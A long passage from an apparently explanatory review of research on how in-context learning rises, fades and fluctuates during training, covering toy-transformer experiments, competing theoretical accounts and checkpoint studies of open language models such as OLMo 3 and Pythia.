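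Suppose training always pairs "ka" with 412, "ro" with 87 and "mi" with 1190. A training sequence might then be "ka 412, ro 87, ka ?". The researchers used four tests, each breaking this pattern in a different way. The table shows the answers that three strategies would produce.

| Test | Example | Matching in context | Memory limited to labels in the prompt | Pure memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context | ka 0, ro 1, ka ? | 0 | A guess | A guess |
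| In-weights | mi 1190, ro 87, ka ? | Wrong | Wrong | 412 |
| Context-constrained | mi 412, ro 87, ka ? | A guess | 412 | 412 |
| Flip | ka 87, ro 412, ka ? | 87 | 412 | 412 |

After in-context learning had faded, the network chose correctly between the two labels 98.7% of the time on the context-constrained test, where guessing gives 50%. But on the in-weights test, even in a run 16 times as long, it got only 0.08% of answers right, which is above the 0.008% expected from guessing among 12,800 labels but still negligible. If the network had simply memorised the labels, it should have done well on that test too.

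So the network's weights stored which label belonged to each character, but the network could produce the correct label only if it appeared somewhere in the prompt. Singh and colleagues call this hybrid strategy context-constrained in-weights learning.

The two strategies give opposite answers on the Flip test, so the test shows the balance between them. At first, the network mostly followed the prompt. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, both strategies were present, and the balance shifted steadily until the network always gave the label from training.

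### The second layer stays and the first layer changes

When in-context learning was strongest, it relied on an ordinary induction circuit. In "ka 412, ro 87, ka ?", the first layer stores "ka" at the position of 412, and the second layer matches it to the second "ka" and copies 412.

After the decline, the second-layer heads still attended from the query to a label and copied it. But at each label, the first-layer heads now attended to the label itself instead of the character before it.

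The researchers think that the first layer now converts each label into a representation of the character that normally goes with it. On this reading, 412 carries "ka" in both cases, but the information comes from the prompt early on and from the weights later. Throughout, the second layer compares the query with the character each label carries. This also explains the Flip test. In "ka 87, ro 412, ka ?", the early circuit stores "ka" at 87, while the later one derives "ka" from 412. The researchers could not directly verify how the first layer encodes the characters.

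Swapping layers between checkpoints showed where the change happens. Replacing the second layer of earlier checkpoints with the one from the end of training left their behaviour unchanged past the initial plateau, even at the peak of in-context learning. Putting the first layer from one checkpoint into later ones made them behave like that earlier checkpoint. The switch therefore happens almost entirely in the first layer.

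The hybrid strategy doesn't need two layers, since a one-layer network learned it just as well. Yet in the two-layer network, accuracy on the context-constrained test fell below 60% when the researchers removed the first layer's contribution to either matching or copying. The two strategies seem to have developed using the same parts of the network.

### Why it appears if it does not last

Singh and colleagues give three conditions for a network to develop in-context learning on the way to the hybrid strategy, instead of learning the hybrid directly. In-context learning must be useful, close to the path towards the hybrid, and fast to learn.

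It is useful by design, since every training sequence contains the query character and matching lowers the loss.

Training on sequences with reshuffled labels, which a network can solve only by matching, provides evidence that in-context learning lies on the way to the strategy that replaces it. A new network got stuck on a long plateau, which is surprising because in-context learning had appeared quickly in ordinary training, where it was not the only option. A network given the second layer from a finished ordinary run learned the reshuffled data quickly.

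That second layer might have kept traces of the earlier in-context learning, so they repeated the test with second layers from a network trained only on sequences like "mi 412, ro 87, ka ?", where matching characters is useless. Layers taken after about 10 to 32 million training sequences still let in-context learning develop. Earlier ones had not formed enough, and later ones were probably too specialised.

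To test whether in-context learning has to emerge quickly, they took checkpoints of the same specialised network and continued training them on ordinary bursty data. In-context learning appeared for a while from the early checkpoints but never from the late ones, so it has to emerge before the hybrid is complete. Training on few characters also produces no in-context learning, perhaps because the hybrid forms too soon. The two-layer network never developed it with 1,600 characters and five drawings of each.

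Two simpler explanations failed. When the researchers stopped first-layer heads from attending to the previous token, the hybrid developed on nearly the same schedule, so in-context learning is not a necessary step towards it. They also removed the three first-layer heads that had become previous-token heads, retrained from the same starting weights, and saw only a slight delay, so in-context learning isn't an accident of those weights either.

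However, the result depends on the design. The two-layer network never learned from context with two other common ways of encoding position. In-context learning faded and then came back in networks with added feed-forward layers and five drawings per character. The researchers left such networks out of the main analysis because they could not tell which strategy was final.

### A loss function with the same behaviour

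To see whether these ingredients are enough, Singh and colleagues wrote down a small mathematical model. Gradient descent adjusts four lists of numbers, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, to minimise

$$\Big(\|a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\|^2 + \mu\Big)\;\|d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\|^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\|a\otimes d\|^2$$

Stars mark target values. The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry of one list by every entry of the next, so a product is correct only when all its factors are correct.

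The lists $b$ and $c$ stand for the shared second layer, $a$ for first-layer heads that attend to the previous token, and $d$ for first-layer heads that attend to the current token. The bracket is the error of in-context learning, and the factor after it is the error of the hybrid. Because the two errors are multiplied, either strategy can reduce the loss, just as either can answer a training question. The constant $\mu$ is a small error that in-context learning can never remove. The last term, with strength $\alpha$, penalises having both $a$ and $d$, because they compete for the same heads.

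The effect is easy to follow if each list is a single number with a target of 1. With $\mu$ and $\alpha$ both 0.1, the loss is:

| What the network has learned | Loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | (1 + 0.1) × 1 + 0 = 1.1 |
| In-context learning only | (0 + 0.1) × 1 + 0 = 0.1 |
| Both strategies | (0 + 0.1) × 0 + 0.1 = 0.1 |
| The hybrid only | (1 + 0.1) × 0 + 0 = 0 |

In-context learning emerges during training because it removes most of the loss. Once it has formed, the bracket is 0.1 instead of 1.1, so the training signal for $d$ is about one eleventh of what it would otherwise be. That is still enough for $d$ to keep growing, and as it grows, the competition term pushes $a$ back towards zero.

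In the simulations, the researchers gave $d$ 160 entries and the other lists 20 each, because longer lists take longer to learn. In-context learning then rose and fell much as it had in the real network. The hybrid also got briefly worse just as in-context learning was nearly complete. The researchers had not planned for this, but they later found the same bump in the real network's loss curves. Still, they set the speeds, $\mu$, and $\alpha$ by hand, so the model shows that these ingredients can produce the pattern, but not that their sizes are right.

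### An exact copy makes the ability last

If $\mu$ is zero, in-context learning can also reach zero loss, and the network permanently keeps whichever strategy it learns faster. To apply this to a real network, Singh and colleagues needed to know where matching falls short. Matching has to connect two different drawings of the same character, whereas the hybrid connects a drawing to a fixed label.

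They removed that handicap by making the matching drawing in the context an exact copy of the query. Each character still had 20 drawings, so memorising was as hard as before. In-context learning appeared and stayed, and the network followed the prompt on the Flip test until the end of training.

With the same change, in-context learning also showed no sign of decline in 12-layer networks with feed-forward layers and eight labelled characters in the context, three of them exact copies of the query. This second result is weaker, because in-context learning declines so slowly in networks of this size that it had not fully faded in the comparison run either.

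In Bratulić and colleagues' experiments with photographs, by contrast, exact copies helped in-context learning to appear. Both results depend on how hard it is to match two items.

### Other explanations of the decline

A separate group, led by Bryan Chan, traces the decline to familiarity. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, describe a network as a gate between two predictors:

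$$\text{prediction} = \alpha(x)\, g(x) + \big(1-\alpha(x)\big)\, h(x)$$

Here $g$ answers from memory, $h$ copies labels from the context, and the gate $\alpha$, which has nothing to do with the $\alpha$ above, picks whichever has the lower expected error on input $x$. With $C$ possible labels, the avoidable error of memory after $N$ examples of an item is about

$$\frac{C-1}{2}\cdot\frac{\ln N}{N}$$

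For ten labels, memory's error is 0.21 nats after 100 examples of an item and 0.004 after 10,000. The context predictor's error never reaches zero, because irrelevant examples always skew its predictions slightly. In one of the paper's settings, a single irrelevant example among eight leaves an error of at least 0.028 nats, so memory becomes more accurate somewhere between 100 and 10,000 examples of the item. In-context learning should therefore fade item by item, starting with the most common.

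Small transformers mostly behaved as the theory predicted. With five common classes and five rare ones, they stopped using the context for the common classes first, and for a time did both kinds of learning at once. Adding enough noise to the items made memory unreliable and kept in-context learning from fading. But the theory failed on handwritten characters with heavy noise, where in-context learning faded even though a network trained to rely on memory never became more accurate than one trained to rely on context.

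Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, explain the outcome by how fast two separate circuits learn. In their one-layer network, attention does the matching, a feed-forward network does the memorising, and their outputs are added. Each slows the other only by leaving less error to learn from. The time needed to memorise $K$ items grew roughly as $K^{0.7}$, so with enough items, matching forms first even if the network has room to memorise everything. The theory predicts that the number of items needed grows as context length to the power 1.43, and the measured power was 1.41, an unusually close match for this area.

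Fading needs a further ingredient in this account, a penalty on the attention weights. Once the network can match, the loss is about

$$m\,e^{-w} + \frac{\lambda w^2}{2}$$

where $w$ is the strength of the attention head's contribution, $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty, and $m$ is 1 when the network has memorised nothing and approaches 0 as it memorises everything. The best $w$ satisfies $w e^{w} = m/\lambda$. With $\lambda$ at 0.001, it gives:

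| $m$ | Best $w$ | Probability of the right label from context alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 99.5% |
| 0.001 | 0.57 | 64% |
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 50% |

As memory improves, the context stops being worth its cost. Without the penalty, $w$ keeps growing and in-context learning stays.

This conflicts with the 2023 experiments, where in-context learning faded without a penalty but persisted with one on all the weights. Nguyen and Reddy reply that a penalty on all the weights acts on both circuits, so its effects are hard to separate. That could explain why a penalty sometimes helps, but not why in-context learning fades without one.

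The exact-copy result suggests a way to reconcile them. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, the context always contains an identical copy of the query item, so matching has no lasting handicap and should persist unless something else penalises it. An experiment by Bryan Chan and colleagues is consistent with this. In-context learning lasted for millions of steps when there was no noise and the context held a single, always relevant example, though this was an easy case because the network only had to copy the one label it saw. A better test would be to repeat Nguyen and Reddy's experiment with inexact copies and no penalty. If in-context learning then faded, the handicap alone would be enough to cause the fading.

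The regression experiments need a more general explanation, because the network there memorises tasks and not labels. For Carroll and colleagues, training first finds a simple solution with a higher loss and later a complex one with a lower loss. They borrow a result from Bayesian statistics, in which the log-odds of the simple solution after $n$ samples are roughly

$$\Delta\lambda\,\ln n - n\,\Delta L$$

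Here $\Delta L$ is the loss advantage of the complex solution and $\Delta\lambda$ is its extra complexity. They estimate complexity by nudging the trained weights and measuring how much the loss rises. If $\Delta L$ is 0.01 and $\Delta\lambda$ is 50, the complex solution becomes favored after about 55,000 samples. Halving $\Delta L$ and doubling $\Delta\lambda$ delays this to about 250,000. Wurgaft and colleagues' crossover formula describes a similar trade-off.

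Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on task pools of different sizes. With 16 to 128 tasks, the networks first approached ridge regression and then moved towards the memorising predictor. With 362 or more they stayed near ridge, and with 182 or 256 they ended in between. The measured complexity of the memorising networks rose with the number of tasks and passed that of ridge at about the number where the detour through ridge first appeared, as the theory requires. But it levelled off above 32 tasks, which the theory does not predict. The theory also implies that every network should eventually memorise, and the researchers could not explain why those with the largest pools never did.

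Some of Turnbull and Simon's networks with fixed internal features also generalised for a while before drifting towards the memorising predictor. These networks can't form circuits, so shared or competing circuits aren't necessary for fading, though they may still explain it in the two-layer network.

### What this would mean for language models

Applied to a language model that trains for longer and longer, the accounts lead to different expectations:

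| Cause of fading | What should happen with longer training |
|---|---|
| Matching is slightly less accurate than the hybrid | Copying of repeated words lasts, while use of merely similar examples may fade |
| Items become familiar | The model stops relying on context for common items first, and keeps relying on it for new ones |
| A weight penalty outweighs the remaining benefit | Fading depends on how strongly the penalty acts on attention |
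| Enough data repays the complexity of memorising | Fading comes later the more tasks the text contains, possibly after any affordable run |

Singh and colleagues thought in 2023 that the large vocabulary and Zipfian word frequencies of text might be delaying the decline of in-context learning in language models. They warned that small models trained for unusually long might lose the ability without their developers noticing, and advised developers to test for it during training. They also speculated that weight decay, which developers already use for other reasons, might be preserving it.

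How far this warning applies to natural text depends partly on how fixed the associations in the text are. In the toy data, a character has the same label every time it appears. In text, "Ingrid" can precede different surnames in different documents, so there is no single surname to memorise. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) varied the number of labelling schemes in a task where a small transformer had to classify points from 30 labelled examples. With only two schemes in the training data, the network memorised them immediately. With 4, 8 or 16, in-context learning appeared and then faded. With 512 or 2,048, it was much more persistent. Text contains both fixed associations, such as Egypt and its capital, and associations that change between documents, such as the names of characters in novels.

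For fixed facts, a shift to memory would often do no harm, because memory and the prompt usually agree, but it would show up when they conflict. Bryan Chan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a Google model with 1.8 billion weights, on eight invented facts, such as that Kaitlyn lives in Kingston. They then wrote prompts that said each person lives in a made-up city, "Kjheergg", and asked where that person lives. The original model followed the prompt all eight times. The fine-tuned model followed it four times, gave the memorised city twice, and produced a garbled name twice. Fine-tuning a model on a fact can therefore make it ignore the prompt on that fact, but eight questions about those facts can't show that its general ability to learn from examples has declined.

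The toy data also contain only one task format. Once the network has another way to label characters, matching has no other use, so training can remove it. In a language model, the same heads could help with names, quotations, code and tables, and training on each of these would reinforce them. Memorization also remains useful because, as Bryan Chan and colleagues point out, the start of a document provides no context to learn from. Training on natural text can therefore sustain both kinds of learning.

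The hybrid strategy depends on the format even more, because it works only when the correct label is always one of two in the prompt. Few-shot classification prompts guarantee this, but most text doesn't. When a model labels film reviews, "positive" and "negative" both appear in the demonstrations, and the model can pick the one that fits the review without learning anything from how the demonstrations pair reviews with labels. The film-review prompt with swapped labels is in effect a Flip test. Toy networks usually change their answer to that test once and permanently, whereas Wen and colleagues saw language models switch back and forth during pretraining.

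## How in-context learning changes over trillions of tokens of real text

Toy networks in the fading experiments usually learn to use the context first, then shift towards relying on memory and stay there. If language models followed the same course, their few-shot ability would rise to a peak during pretraining and then decline. Researchers can now check this against hundreds of checkpoints from open models, and so far they have not found this pattern.

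Ordinary few-shot accuracy doesn't decline. Wen and colleagues tested two OLMo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, and two Apertus models, with 8 and 70 billion, throughout pretraining. When the demonstrations had correct labels, accuracy on sentiment and topic classification stayed between 80% and 100%. The models were trained on 9 to 90 times as much data as the Chinchilla rule recommends, a common estimate of the amount of data that makes best use of a given amount of computing.

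But a model can do well on such tasks by recognising them and answering from memory. So Wen and colleagues also wrote prompts where following the demonstrated task gives a different answer from following a superficial pattern.

### Counting or calculating

One of their tests uses simple sums:

```
8 - 7 = 1
1 + 1 = 2
192 - 189 = 3
68 - 60 =
```

All the demonstrations are correct, but their answers also go up by one each time. A model that subtracts writes 8, while one that continues the count writes 4. The real prompts have 32 demonstrations, so continuing the count gives 33.

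After 2.17 trillion tokens of training, the larger OLMo 3 model got 81% of these problems right. At 2.19 trillion it got 0%, and at 2.21 trillion it got 81.7%. The collapse and recovery took 40 billion tokens, less than 2% of the training up to that point.

Counting relies entirely on the prompt, while subtraction requires the model to recognise the task and then use arithmetic stored in its weights. The competition between them therefore differs from the one between context and memory studied in toy models. Wen and colleagues compare it to the competition between heads that continue patterns and function-vector heads, though they didn't identify the heads involved.

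In a related test, every demonstration has the same answer and the new problem has a different one. The smaller OLMo 3 model scored near 0% on a letter-counting version throughout pretraining. The larger model solved such problems more often, but could suddenly stop doing so.

The swings also affect questions that require several steps. Given 90 innocuous facts about Adolf Hitler, such as the name of his dog, the larger model could name him about 90% of the time from 2 trillion tokens onwards. Its accuracy on follow-up questions, such as who his doctor was, varied from 20% to 95% between neighbouring checkpoints. However, this test has only five questions, so one or two could account for much of the swing.

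### Labels with swapped meanings

The tests with swapped labels are closer to the toy experiments, because the demonstrations contradict what the model learned in training. Wen and colleagues used eight datasets, with 24 to 100 demonstrations per prompt. On many of the datasets, the models alternated between following the demonstrations and following the usual meaning of the labels.

Across the tests, models generally followed the demonstrated task more often as they grew larger and trained for longer. On IMDB, a collection of long film reviews, the small models' accuracy on the swapped labels never reached 50%, so they mostly kept calling positive reviews positive, while the large models often followed the swapped labels. The toy networks showed the opposite trend and came to rely less on the prompt.

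But a larger model also uses more computation per token. When Wen and colleagues compared models that had used the same total computation, the larger ones had no advantage. The benefit of size may therefore come partly from the extra computation.

A checkpoint that follows swapped labels on one dataset may not do so on another. Across checkpoints, the correlation between accuracy on IMDB and SST-2, both made up of film reviews, was only 0.43. Between sentiment and topic classification it was close to zero. But when Wen and colleagues reworded the reviews in a dataset, accuracy on the two versions rose and fell together. So the models don't seem to switch between memory and context on all tasks at once. The researchers suspect that IMDB's longer reviews contain more words like "happy", which make the model more likely to give the usual label.

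Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) had already found, in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, that in-context learning fluctuates during pretraining. They tested checkpoints of Pythia and several other model families on 16 classification datasets. They gave the demonstrations random labels to measure how well a model recognises a familiar task, and arbitrary symbols as labels to measure how well it learns a new mapping. The two scores often moved in opposite directions between checkpoints, which they interpret as competition between the two abilities.

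In some models, the two scores moved in opposite directions in more than half of the intervals. This is the main evidence for competition, but it is weaker than it sounds because two unrelated scores would do the same about half the time by chance. Models with more intense competition also tended to have worse final few-shot accuracy (correlation −0.59). Larger Pythia models generally showed less intense competition, which would make sense if the two abilities compete for space.

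### Whether the swings are real

Wen and colleagues checked several simpler explanations. Noisy testing is an unlikely one, because accuracy on ordinary datasets stayed stable under the same procedure and each result averages four random choices of demonstrations.

Accuracy can also exaggerate a small change. If a model slightly favours the right answer on every problem, a slight shift can take it from 100% to 0%. Here, though, the shift would have to be larger. If the model's log-odds of the correct answer over the counted answer follow a bell curve across problems, their average is about 0.9 standard deviations above zero at 81% accuracy. For the model to get all of the test's 494 problems wrong, the average must be about three standard deviations below zero. It would have to move almost four standard deviations and then move back. Wen and colleagues also found swings in the difference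 between the two answers' probabilities, which doesn't depend on a cut-off.

Another possibility is that each training step pushes the weights sharply back and forth. The researchers trained a checkpoint for one more step on random pretraining text, and its answers hardly changed, even at a very high learning rate. This rules out large jumps from single steps, but not a drift that builds up over the 20 billion tokens between checkpoints. Averaging the weights of five consecutive checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't remove them, so some of the drift may be back-and-forth movement that averaging cancels.

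The swings can also matter after pretraining. Wen and colleagues chose two checkpoints of the larger OLMo 3 model, one at 4.5 trillion tokens that did well on their tests and one at 4.9 trillion that did badly. After the same training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. After general post-training, the earlier one was also more robust to attacks that supply the beginning of a harmful answer (53% against 21%). These results compare only one pair of checkpoints, though the earlier one also beat other nearby checkpoints that the researchers sampled.

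### Limited capacity and recent data

Wen and colleagues think the cause is competition for capacity. On their account, a model learns shallow circuits early in training, and more general circuits must later compete with them for limited space. The most recent data may then determine which circuits win. This is a hypothesis, because the researchers inferred the competition from the models' answers and did not trace the circuits.

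Wen and colleagues tested the role of the data by continuing to train a checkpoint of the larger OLMo 3 model on text selected for its effect on the counting test in the original run. Text that had encouraged arithmetic kept the model doing arithmetic, and text that had encouraged counting kept it counting. With randomly chosen text, the model kept swinging between the two. Wen and colleagues describe the experiment as small and preliminary, and it covers only one test.

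The result is surprising because the pretraining data were randomly shuffled. If documents average 1,000 tokens, 20 billion tokens contain 20 million of them. A kind of document that makes up one in a thousand would appear about 20,000 times, and that count would typically vary by only 0.7%, compared with 22% for a kind that makes up one in a million and appears about 20 times. So if the mix of documents causes the swings, either very rare documents have a large effect or the model is extremely sensitive to small changes in common ones. The order of the documents might also matter.

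*Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) argues that the order in which a model acquires linguistic abilities must come from changes inside the model, because the training mix stays the same. That argument works for slow trends, but it doesn't rule out that recent training data affects prompts where the model is almost undecided between two answers.

Another possible reason for the swings is that ordinary training hardly penalises them. Pretraining text contains few series of unrelated sums whose answers count upwards, so doing the sum and continuing the count rarely conflict. A model's preference between them could therefore drift while its loss keeps falling smoothly, even if the model has enough capacity. Adding a small number of conflicting prompts to the training data could separate this explanation from a shortage of capacity. If the swings then stopped in small models as well as large ones,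 capacity would probably not be the main cause.

### From copying an ending to combining two

Yang and colleagues found a more orderly progression with their made-up-word test, which asks for a combination of endings that the prompt hasn't shown. These lines from one prompt contain the information that matters:

```
big trum = trum-or
many pab = pab-nak
big one zud = zud-or-um
big many wug =
```

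The correct answer is "wug-or-nak", while copying from the closest example gives "wug-or-um".

To find out which part of the prompt controls the answer, the researchers stopped the final position from attending to particular words. When they blocked "um" in the closest example, Pythia-2.8B went from favouring the copied answer by 2.1 nats to favouring the correct one by 2.6. When they blocked "many" in the question, Qwen3-8B went from favouring the correct answer by 8.9 nats to favouring the copied one by 1.5. So the nearest example largely controls Pythia's answer, while the requested value, "many", largely controls Qwen's.

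Of the 17 finished models, six strongly favoured the copied answer, eight strongly favoured the correct one, and three fell in between. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the Pythia model with 12 billion weights copied, while a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion answered correctly.

The Pythia models did represent the requested value internally. The researchers replaced this representation with one from a prompt that requested the other value. The models then wrote the new combination 59% to 69% of the time if it already appeared in the prompt, but at most 8% of the time if it didn't. Their main difficulty was therefore constructing a combination that wasn't already in the prompt.

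The researchers then followed OLMo-2-7B through training. Most of the dates below are points at which a fitted curve crosses a chosen threshold.

| What changes | Tokens of training |
|---|---|
| The answer starts with the right made-up word (85%) | 11 billion |
| The model gives the right ending for the first attribute (70%) | 76 billion |
| It writes combinations already shown in the prompt (50%) | 224 billion |
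| It gives the right ending for the second attribute (70%) | 338 billion |
| The requested value affects the answer more than the closest example does | 336 to 630 billion |
| It ranks the correct new form first of four more often than chance (25%) | 1.5 trillion, or 1.8 trillion on new prompts |
| It writes the correct new form without being given options (15%) | 3.6 trillion |

The model had learned the separate parts of the task long before it could combine them. An ordinary accuracy test would not have shown most of this progress, because accuracy was still below chance when the requested value began to determine the model's answer. Even the last two thresholds are low. After 3.9 trillion tokens, the model ranked the correct form first on 53% of prompts but wrote it unaided on only 17%.

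The size of the delay depends on the format. When Yang and colleagues used short codes instead of word endings, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy passed chance at about 143 billion tokens, about a tenth of the tokens it needed with word endings. The requested value began to determine the model's output at about the same time, and the model wrote new combinations before it could reliably write ones already in the prompt. The order in the table is therefore not a general rule about combining information.

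### How often the same order appears

Yang and colleagues tested the final model from each of sixteen other training series to see whether other models learn the task. Marin-8B, Comma, SmolLM3-3B and OLMo-3-7B ranked the correct form first on more than 80% of prompts. Apertus-8B did so on 42%, which the researchers count as partial success. The other eleven scored 17% or less, below the 25% expected from guessing.

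More training doesn't guarantee success. Comma passed chance by 818 billion tokens, while OLMoE-1B-7B still had not done so after 5 trillion.

The researchers also followed 17 models through training, including six from that group of sixteen. Seven ended above chance. In six of those, the requested value first took control at or before the sampled checkpoint where accuracy passed chance. The seventh, Marin-8B, had already passed both points at its first public checkpoint, so the order is unknown. None of the ten models that ended below chance showed a lasting switch of control.

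The switch was not always orderly. In OLMo-2-13B, the requested value became the stronger influence, then the closest example did, then the requested value again. In an older OLMo model with 7 billion weights, the two influences stayed nearly equal until 2.3 trillion tokens, after its accuracy had started to rise. Only three of the seven successful models met all six of the researchers' criteria for an orderly change.

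Even in OLMo-2-7B, which switched only once, the effect of blocking the requested value still varied between 2.9 and 5.3 nats at neighbouring checkpoints after a trillion tokens. It stayed larger than the effect of blocking the closest example, so control never switched back. This may help reconcile the two studies, because fluctuations of the same size would reverse a model's answer if its two strategies were nearly equal in strength, but not if one were much stronger.

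The results depend on the test. On the made-up words, OLMo-3-7B switched once, between 411 and 600 billion tokens, and later gave mostly correct answers. In Wen and colleagues' letter-counting test, the same model repeated the demonstrated answer throughout pretraining.

### Which added data changed the models

In the continued-training experiments with SmolLM2, one model was trained with artificial documents that defined endings and then used them. After a billion tokens, it wrote the correct new form 99% of the time, compared with about 1% for the models trained on ordinary text or natural definitions.

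In a smaller model with 360 million weights, the artificial documents worked about as well when every combination they asked for already appeared on another word, and so gave no practice with new combinations. Both kinds of document gave repeated practice at answering from temporary definitions.

Suppressing copying in a trained model doesn't by itself teach it an alternative. The researchers penalised ten heads that favoured the copied answer until those heads almost stopped attending to the closest ending, yet the model never wrote the correct form. Models in the HAPAX experiments did learn abstractive tasks without being rewarded for copying, but they were trained from scratch on text that still rewarded other uses of the context.

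Yang and colleagues also had a language model rewrite real documents as exercises, each with a definition or rule and a question that required it. They trained SmolLM2 on 57 million tokens of these. Compared with training on the original documents, this raised accuracy when the demonstrations used made-up labels, by 17.6 percentage points on TREC, a question-classification dataset, and by 3.7 points on a set of Yahoo questions. It also raised accuracy when the labels' meanings were swapped.

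Neither kind of training helped with the other's task. The exercises left performance on made-up words unchanged, and the artificial documents lowered accuracy on film reviews with swapped labels by 3.2 points. The exercises also made the model slightly worse at some reasoning tasks that depend on the prompt. This lack of transfer matches the low correlations between datasets that Wen and colleagues found, and both results suggest that models learn several separate ways of using a prompt.

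A small amount of data late in training can also have a visible effect. OLMo-2-7B ranked the correct form first on 53% of prompts at the end of ordinary pretraining. After 5 billion more tokens from a different mix used in mid-training, this rose to 64%. Yang and colleagues could not separate the effect of the new mix from that of further training.

### A common order of skills

Some of the changes are orderly. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested models with 410 million to 13 billion weights on 91 small tasks. Some tasks needed one operation, such as turning "run" into "running". Others combined operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING".

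The researchers recorded when each model first reached 80% accuracy on each task and compared the order of the tasks across 45 pairs of models. The average rank correlation was 0.81, even though the models came from different families and were trained on different data. Copying and simple questions about who a pronoun refers to came first, followed by changing letter case, changing word form, and translating. Harder tasks came last or did not appear.

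Combined tasks usually appeared after their parts, as in Yang and colleagues' experiment. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task appeared after its parts or together with them. In 19 it appeared before one part, and in three it appeared before both. Those three all involved taking the first letter of a word.

Tasks that a model never mastered all tied for last place, so some of the agreement between models reflects which tasks were too hard for all of them. The agreement also fell substantially when Liu and colleagues measured progress relative to each model's own best score. The models therefore mainly share the order in which they reach a fixed level of accuracy on different tasks.

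This finding is compatible with repeated reversals. Liu and colleagues recorded only the first time a model passed the threshold, so a later collapse would not affect the order. They also covered only the first trillion tokens, and OLMo 3's collapse on the counting test came after two trillion. None of their tasks set a superficial pattern against the right answer, and performance on ordinary tasks was stable in Wen and colleagues' tests.

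Other researchers have found similar regularities at a finer scale than whole tasks. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports that models' predictions first match the statistics of single words and short phrases, then those of longer phrases. *Humans and transformer LMs* reports that models took fewer than 100 training steps to learn which verbs take an object, but more than 1,000 to handle relative clauses.

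A model's internal states can also change well before its answers become correct. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) tested OLMo-2-7B on prompts that stated several facts and asked about one of them. After 17 billion tokens, the model chose the right fact 24.9% of the time, no better than guessing among four options. But its internal states already had part of the structure that it later used to locate facts by their order in the prompt.

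### A toy model with several stages

Toy models can also develop in stages if the task requires more than copying. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on three tasks that each paired the same 64 items with labels differently. The network was given four labelled items from one task and had to label a fifth that was not among them, so it had to infer which task was in use and recall the item's label for that task.

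Accuracy rose in three steps. The network first ignored the context and scored 30% to 40%, roughly what it would get by guessing among an item's three possible labels. It then used the labels in the context, but without matching them to their items, and reached about 75%. Finally, it used the complete item-label pairs and reached 100%.

The middle strategy works by elimination. Suppose there are only two tasks and eight items, and each task uses each of eight labels once. In one task "ka" goes with label 3, and in the other it goes with label 5. If label 5 already appears in the context with another item, "ka" can't also have it, so the answer must be 3. With $K$ items and four examples, the wrong label appears in the context with probability $4/(K-1)$. Otherwise the network has to guess, so its accuracy is

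$$\frac{4}{K-1} + \frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{4}{K-1}\right)$$

This gives 79% for eight items and 56% for 32. Minegishi and colleagues restricted networks to this strategy, and the results closely matched the prediction. The prediction also explains why the middle stage disappears when there are many items, since elimination then hardly helps.

When each layer had two attention heads instead of one, the steps in accuracy mostly disappeared. One head ignored the context while the other learned to use the pairs. The second head still changed abruptly from one strategy to another, but the combined accuracy rose smoothly. Something similar could happen in language models, which have hundreds or thousands of heads. In GPT2-XL, labels attended to their examples most strongly in early layers, and the query attended to labels in later ones, as in the toy network's final strategy. But the similarity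 is only in average attention patterns, measured in a fully trained model.

### Whether a toy account could explain the reversals

The multi-stage model matches Yang and colleagues' results better than a model with one switch, because it has intermediate strategies and hidden changes before the final one. Long delays are also largely compatible with toy theories, since several predict that some changes take longer when there are more tasks or items to learn. The repeated reversals are harder to explain, because Minegishi and colleagues' network moved through its stages in one direction.

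Wurgaft and colleagues' formula has the same limitation. It adds up evidence for the memorising predictor throughout training, so once memorising has taken over, the formula has no way to return to the general solution. One way to extend it would be to let old evidence fade. In the simplest version, the log-odds of the superficial strategy after each stretch of training would be

$$\eta_{t+1} = \rho\,\eta_t + e_t$$

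where $e_t$ is the evidence from the latest stretch of text and $\rho$ is the share of the old log-odds that survives. Suppose half survives, and the new evidence has an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 2. The log-odds then settle around −1 with a standard deviation of 2.3. The model would favour the right strategy overall, but the superficial one would lead at about a third of checkpoints.

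This would produce repeated reversals and make behaviour depend on recent data, but it would require successive stretches of text to differ much more in their effects than we would expect after random shuffling. The formula's preference for simple solutions may also be a problem. Wen and colleagues tried several measures of how complex a checkpoint's internal solution was, and none reliably predicted whether the checkpoint would follow the demonstrated task. Checkpoints that did follow it could look simple or complex. Those measures differ from the program lengths in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, so this is only indirect evidence against the formula.

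Bryan Chan and colleagues propose a gate that chooses between memory and context separately for each input, which could explain why a checkpoint follows swapped labels on one dataset and ignores them on another. In their theory, though, memory keeps improving on familiar items until it predicts them better than context does, so the gate should switch only once for each item. It could switch back and forth only if the two predictors were almost equally good on real text, so that small changes in either could reverse the choice.

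The account based on shared circuits may be the easiest to extend to language models. In Singh and colleagues' toy network, both strategies used the same second layer, and a change in the first layer was enough to switch between them. In some of their larger networks, in-context learning faded and then returned, though they didn't explain why. If language models share circuits in a similar way, a small change could switch strategies without destroying either one. This would fit OLMo 3's fast recovery on the counting test. The model returned to almost exactly its earlier accuracy within 20 billion tokens, so it probably still had the ability to do the sums when it scored 0%.

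Researchers could test this by swapping layers between the checkpoints at 2.17 and 2.19 trillion tokens, as Singh and colleagues did with their toy network. If a few layers from the earlier checkpoint restored the correct answers, the collapse would be a local change to which strategy controls the output. If no small set of layers restored them, the change would be spread through the network, and a toy model with two competing circuits would probably be too simple to explain it.

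## Can a model learn a task its pretraining text never contained?

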